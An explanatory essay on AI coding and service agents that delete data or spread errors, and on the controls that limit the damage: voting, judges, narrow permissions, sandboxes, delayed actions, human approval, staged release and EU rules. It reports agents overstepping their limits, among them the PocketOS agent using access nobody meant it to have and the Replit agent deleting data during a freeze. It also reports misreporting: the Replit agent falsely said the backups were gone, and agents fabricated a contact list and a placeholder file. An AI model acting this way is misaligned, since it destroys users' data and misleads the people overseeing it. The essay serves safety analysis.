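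In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a fully edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server holding the finished material. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

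TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said the cause was human and no AI agent had acted independently. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) noted that this did not quite rule out AI involvement. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to recut the season, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

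TV4 has a reason to prefer a mundane explanation, but the case against that explanation rests on a claim by anonymous sources. On present evidence, this is not an agent failure. The claim still appeared in coverage after the denial. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gives TV4's explanation beneath the headline but still says in the article that an AI agent wiped the season. Accounts of the loss also varied, from "many hundreds of days" of work in Örn's report to "weeks of editing" in Prada's.

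### Chains of errors and ordinary scripts

PocketOS is the clearest example of an agent doing something an ordinary script would not have done. A script usually stops with an error message when it hits a login problem. The agent looked for a way around the problem, which is also how agents recover from failed commands and finish long tasks. Only its first step, deciding to delete the volume, was plainly a mistake about how to do the job. It then carried out that decision competently, using access that nobody had meant it to have.

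By contrast, an ordinary script did the damage in the case of the 48,218 files, and a programmer who overlooked the junctions could have written the same script. The ten earlier tasks do not seem to have contributed, so the run's length mattered mainly because it gave the agent more chances to make a mistake like this.

At Replit, a person's mistyped command could also have destroyed live data, because the database was shared. But the agent came up with the command itself during a freeze and then falsely told Lemkin that the backups were gone, neither of which a script would have done. The false statement most resembles a growing chain of errors, because it could have persuaded Lemkin to give up on data he could still recover.

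A smaller case shows more clearly how errors compound. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, retells a report that a user filed on GitHub in November 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named "~", which is also the command-line symbol for the user's home folder. The stray folder did no harm until the agent tried to remove it with a command that deleted the contents of the home folder instead.

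OpenAI traced some deletions by GPT-5.6 to a related error. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), says the model tried to point HOME, the setting that records where the home folder is, at a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and were running it without a sandbox or automatic review.

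A person can also approve an agent's mistake. *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes how Gaubert asked Claude Code to remove one out-of-date worktree, a separate working copy of a code repository, and approved its proposal without checking it properly. Within thirty seconds, the agent removed all 29 of his active worktrees, along with any changes he had not committed.

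The final loss depended more on whether a usable copy survived than on how the agent went wrong. Both companies that lost databases got their data back, but the developer with a single current copy reportedly could not. Deleted files can also be harder to recover than people expect. On many solid-state drives, the operating system flags blocks that are no longer needed, and the drive may erase them soon afterwards. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a Claude Code deletion script that ran in the background for four minutes. The agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the script, but recovery software later found only the file names, with zeros in place of the contents.

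These accounts provide little evidence about distribution shift. A project full of junctions may have been unlike the agent's training data, or the agent may have failed to check for them. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the agent on similar projects with and without junctions.

### How common is such harm?

Even a carefully documented report can be wrong. One developer blamed Claude Code for resetting a repository and destroying uncommitted work. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, by timetobuildbob, apparently describes the same case. It lists more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals and a check that found only Claude Code touching the repository. The developer later traced the resets to one of their own tools, running on the same computer, according to the retraction quoted on Hacker News.

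Incident databases inherit such problems because they draw heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database includes a news story saying that the PocketOS deletion wiped out months of customers' data. The AI-generated summary of *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, lists "significant data loss". Neither description fits well with Crane's later report that Railway recovered the data. The OECD summary also mentions a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post is labelled a 30-hour timeline, which need not mean that the service was down throughout.

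These databases are useful for finding cases, but calculating a failure rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of agent sessions, and an estimate of how many failures never become public. Suppose people run 100 million sessions and 20 serious deletions become public. If half of all such deletions become public, there were 40, or one in 2.5 million sessions. If only 1% do, there were 2,000, or one in 50,000 sessions.

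The number of stories can also rise while agents become safer. If the failure rate halves but people use agents ten times as much, there will be five times as many failures. Comparing vendors by the number of stories has the same weakness, because a widely used agent will produce more stories than a rarely used one with the same failure rate.

Public cases also overrepresent dramatic losses. Suppose 1% of 10,000 failures are severe, and the press covers half of the severe ones but only one in a thousand of the others. It will then report 50 severe failures and about ten minor ones, so most of the failures readers see will be severe. Few newspapers would report a failure like one mentioned in passing on Replit's forum. The user says the agent once deleted a whole database table while building an unrelated feature, and that rolling back restored the data.

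Companies that run agents are better placed to calculate how often failures cause harm, but their public statements may not include that rate. Sottiaux referred to "a handful of reports" of deleted files, which counts only the complaints OpenAI investigated. Readers cannot tell whether the problem was rare without knowing how many GPT-5.6 sessions ran in the same settings. Laboratory tests do produce rates, such as the share of tasks in which Rabanser and colleagues' agents broke a rule, but breaking a rule in a simulation need not cause damage, and the mix of tasks differs from real use.

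Counts of reported incidents also mix different causes. In September 2026, leading laboratories were reviewing many episodes in which agents had acted outside their instructions, and these were not necessarily accidents caused by complexity.

Public collections favour dramatic cases, such as a missing database that stops a business within minutes. The total harm may be larger than these collections suggest, because some of the most likely errors are hard to notice. An altered figure in a ledger may go unnoticed for months, and nobody may connect it with an agent. If deployed agents mainly alter content, as the strongest models did in Laban and colleagues' editing tests, public collections will miss much of the damage, and even a company that counts every complaint will underestimate it.

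## Which controls keep an error from doing damage?

Operators can catch some of an agent's mistakes before they take effect and limit the harm from the rest. One of the oldest methods is to do the same work several times and compare the results.

### Repeating the work and taking a vote

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of runs. If three copies attempt each step independently and the system carries the majority answer forward, a step goes wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about three times in 10,000. The share of 100-step runs without an error then rises to 97%, but each run takes three times as much computation.

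If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help and the success rate stays at 37%. If only a tenth of each copy's errors fall on steps that every copy gets wrong, the success rate is 88%. Adding more copies cannot raise it much above 90%, because they all fail on the same one step in 1,000.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made separate calls to the language model GPT-4.1 mini for every move. Each call included a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The calls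 left out the rest of the history so that a long record of old moves could not interfere with the model's output.

For each move, MAKER kept asking until one answer led every other by *k* votes. Let *p* be the chance that a vote is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree. Every sequence of votes that ends in a correct choice has a mirror image, with each vote swapped, that ends in a wrong one. The correct sequence contains *k* more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. It follows that

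chance of choosing correctly = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99% and a lead of three votes, the system chooses wrongly about once in 970,000 moves, which gives it only a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four raises the chance to 99%. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a far longer task needs only a few more votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini's actual error rate was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough. MAKER made every move correctly, though one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

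Voting worked because each call covered a single move. If each call had returned 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, almost no answers would have been entirely correct, and two answers would almost never have matched. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but the filter helped mainly by reducing shared errors. Without it, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

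The puzzle suited the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, a short description of the disks contained everything the model needed for the next move, and correct answers were always identical. An ordinary program can also solve it, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. In deployed systems, two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word, and developers often can't list the steps of a task in advance. Voting also offers little protection when every copy reads the same false premise. In the Turner run, three copies given the same record of having asked Alex might all have voted to keep waiting.

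### Errors that models share

Taking the votes from different models should make their errors less alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs from a set of 71 models did so 60% of the time, while picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

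Wrong answers overlapped more among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those built by different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones can therefore make a vote less independent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible. The figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often a vote would fail.

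Shared errors also make a model less reliable at checking another model's work. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes that the marking model also made. Suppose an agent gets 20 answers wrong, and the judge's own answers to ten of those questions are also wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the ten, the judge approves six mistakes. Using a different model as the judge is therefore only a partial remedy. A judge can do better if it also looks at evidence that the agent never saw or did not use.

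### What would have reached 95 failures

Wang and colleagues found such evidence in most of the failed runs they examined. For each of the 95 runs, they also recorded which safeguards would have detected the error and been able to act on it, and marked the most direct one.

| Safeguard | Would have reached | Most direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
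| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule for stopping runs that are stuck | 40% | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | none |
| Tests of the output | 21% | 8 runs |

These figures are Claude's judgements from the logs. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, so 74% is not a measured rate of prevention. The sample also contains no successful runs, so we cannot tell from it how often a judge would have interrupted an agent that was doing well.

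Restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan. Restoring the state also helps only after something else has detected the error.

The safeguards would have had different effects in the Turner run. Terms that ruled out changes to the user directory could have blocked the renaming. Checking the chat would have shown who had received the question. A rule that ended any run after ten turns without progress would have saved about 70 turns of waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

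Recording sources was most often the direct remedy because many of the faults were fabrications. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what, would have distinguished it from a real export. Using models from different companies did not stop the mistake from spreading.

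### Permissions and limits

A safeguard that depends on noticing errors will miss some of them. Narrow permissions work even when an error goes unnoticed, because the agent doesn't have the access needed to do the damage. The token the PocketOS agent found was meant for managing web domains. If Railway had accepted it only for that purpose, the deletion would have failed.

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent passes work to another, and rechecking authority at every sensitive action. An orchestrator with access to a whole customer database might give a helper agent permission to read one table for an hour. Agents also need their own accounts, since an agent that uses an employee's login can do anything the employee can.

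An agent can make mistakes when choosing permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but an automatic check stopped it.

The strictest restriction is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing also makes the agent less flexible. For example, blocking network access stops it from leaking files, but also from looking up documentation it needs.

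Limits on speed, spending and time cap the damage from actions that an agent is allowed to take:

largest possible damage = permitted rate × time until someone stops the system

Knight Capital's router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. A limit of ten a second would have held it to 27,000, though a broker may need a much higher limit on a busy day. When many copies of a system can make the same mistake, the operator needs a cap on the total as well as on each run. With only a cap of £100 per run, 1,000 runs that go wrong in the same way could lose £100,000.

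Stopping an orchestrator might not stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest passing a shutdown signal down to every one of them and giving each a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

### Reversing actions and repeating them by accident

An operator can make many actions reversible by delaying their final effect. A deleted file can sit in a recycle bin for 30 days, and a payment can wait an hour before it leaves the account.

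In the earlier model of recovery, where the agent repairs 20% of its wrong states at each step, about 36% of 1,000-step runs end in permanent damage. If every irreversible action took effect ten steps later, and repairing an error included cancelling the action it led to, the agent would cancel 89% of the mistaken actions in time, and the share of damaged runs would fall to about 5%. The delay would not help with errors that neither the agent nor anyone else notices.

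After going back to a saved state, an agent may repeat something it has already done. Engineers usually guard against repeated payments with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. If the reply gets lost and the sender tries again with the same label, the server returns the original result without paying twice. Servers keep these labels only for a limited time, as *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out, so a retry that comes too late can count as a new payment. For example, an agent that waits all weekend for approval could exceed a 24-hour limit.

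This protection can fail even when an agent retries immediately. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates a reference number, sends $500 to Bob, and then crashes. The harness restores the state saved before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and writes the request again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Ordinary software would have sent the stored request again, but the model generates a new one, which may also differ in wording or format.

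In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that were restored from a saved state, and in none of the ten runs that weren't. The test used a single model, Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code, and the researchers placed the saved state just before the payment, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But they found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including emails sent twice and repeated charges.

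A harness could prevent the simplest duplicates by creating the reference number itself and storing it outside the saved state. It would still have to determine whether two differently worded requests were for the same payment. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate record of every irreversible action and having a small model compare new requests with that record after a restoration. If only the reference number or time had changed, the agent would receive the old result. If the recipient had changed, the system would block the request until someone confirmed the change was intended. They have not built this system, and the comparing model could also make mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back.

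### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each action becomes less effective as the number of requests grows. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user might also approve 97%.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers waited until partway through a coding session, then replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

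Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default in place of approval requests. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Even so, the decline within sessions fits the common experience of no longer reading a dialogue after accepting it dozens of times.

Using both checks would have blocked few additional dangerous commands. The classifier allowed 116 of them, and the testers refused only six of those, so together they would have blocked just under 90%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. People and models can apparently miss the same dangerous commands too, perhaps because some look ordinary.

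People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though they may often do so out of preference rather than because they spotted a danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If agents send one person 600 requests in an eight-hour day, that person has 48 seconds for each. If automatic rules handle the low-risk, reversible requests and only 60 remain, the reviewer has eight minutes for each. When requests exceed the maximum, the operator can slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut shows why operators need such a plan beforehand. Operators can also add known mistakes to the queue to measure how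 many the reviewers catch. Reviewers need the authority to stop an agent as well as to refuse a request.

### Staged release

An operator can also limit harm by giving an agent more freedom only as evidence supports it. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, recommends this for agents used in cyber defence, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Reid and colleagues describe starting in a sandbox with a few agents and a small set of possible actions, then adding more as the results justify it. They also recommend introducing faults, such as a late reply or a corrupted output from another agent, to see whether the error spreads through the system.

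A small release limits the harm while operators learn how the system behaves, but it can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent does serious damage once in 10,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of showing no such damage. The trial must also measure the right thing, and OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did not.

### Do safeguards add to the danger?

Perrow argued that safeguards can cause accidents, because each one adds parts that may interact in ways nobody planned. Examples include the faulty safety device at Three Mile Island, the confirmation requests that held up Waymo's cars, and the content filter that ended many of the Magentic-One runs.

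Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. From the 1980s, they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power stations and other organisations that had few serious accidents despite doing hazardous work. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and encouraged staff to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, the person who knew most about the problem could take charge, whatever their rank. The researchers' work became known as high-reliability theory, which holds that an organisation can be more reliable than its individual parts if it keeps practising and learns from near misses.

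The record of these organisations doesn't settle the dispute. A pilot who misses a landing on a carrier can usually circle and try again, so the work has more slack than Perrow's tightly coupled systems. The theory based on these organisations also relies on people who learn from near misses. An agent that starts each session afresh learns nothing from the last one unless someone changes its instructions, memory, tools or training.

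Perrow's objection applies more to some safeguards than to others. A judge, an approval queue or an automatic restoration adds a part that can fail or interact with the rest, as happened with the duplicate payments. Removing a permission the agent does not need reduces the number of possible interactions. A pause, like the one in the flash crash, loosens the coupling. This is a reason to remove unnecessary permissions before adding more supervision, and to test each new safeguard with the rest of the system.

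### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these controls compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. It mentions redundancy and backup plans as ways to achieve this. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen with the lender that learns only from the loans it grants.

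Article 72 requires a system's provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, including its interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to monitor it, assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

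None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Even then, the high-risk rules would generally not cover a coding agent that deletes a company's database, because ordinary software development is not one of the listed uses.

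The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts systems of interacting agents by who can govern them. In the simplest case, one organisation runs every agent and can impose any control it likes. In the next, several organisations share a set of rules, such as the terms of a marketplace. In the last, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The report imposes no duties and does not prescribe particular controls.

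An organisation can move from the first case to another without noticing. For example, a company may design its service agent for human customers, and then a customer sends an agent of their own. The company can still restrict its own agent, but it can't inspect or shut down the customer's. If its agent then makes a binding commitment by mistake, the company has to rely on the other side's cooperation, the contract or the courts to reverse it, and all of these work far more slowly than the agents.
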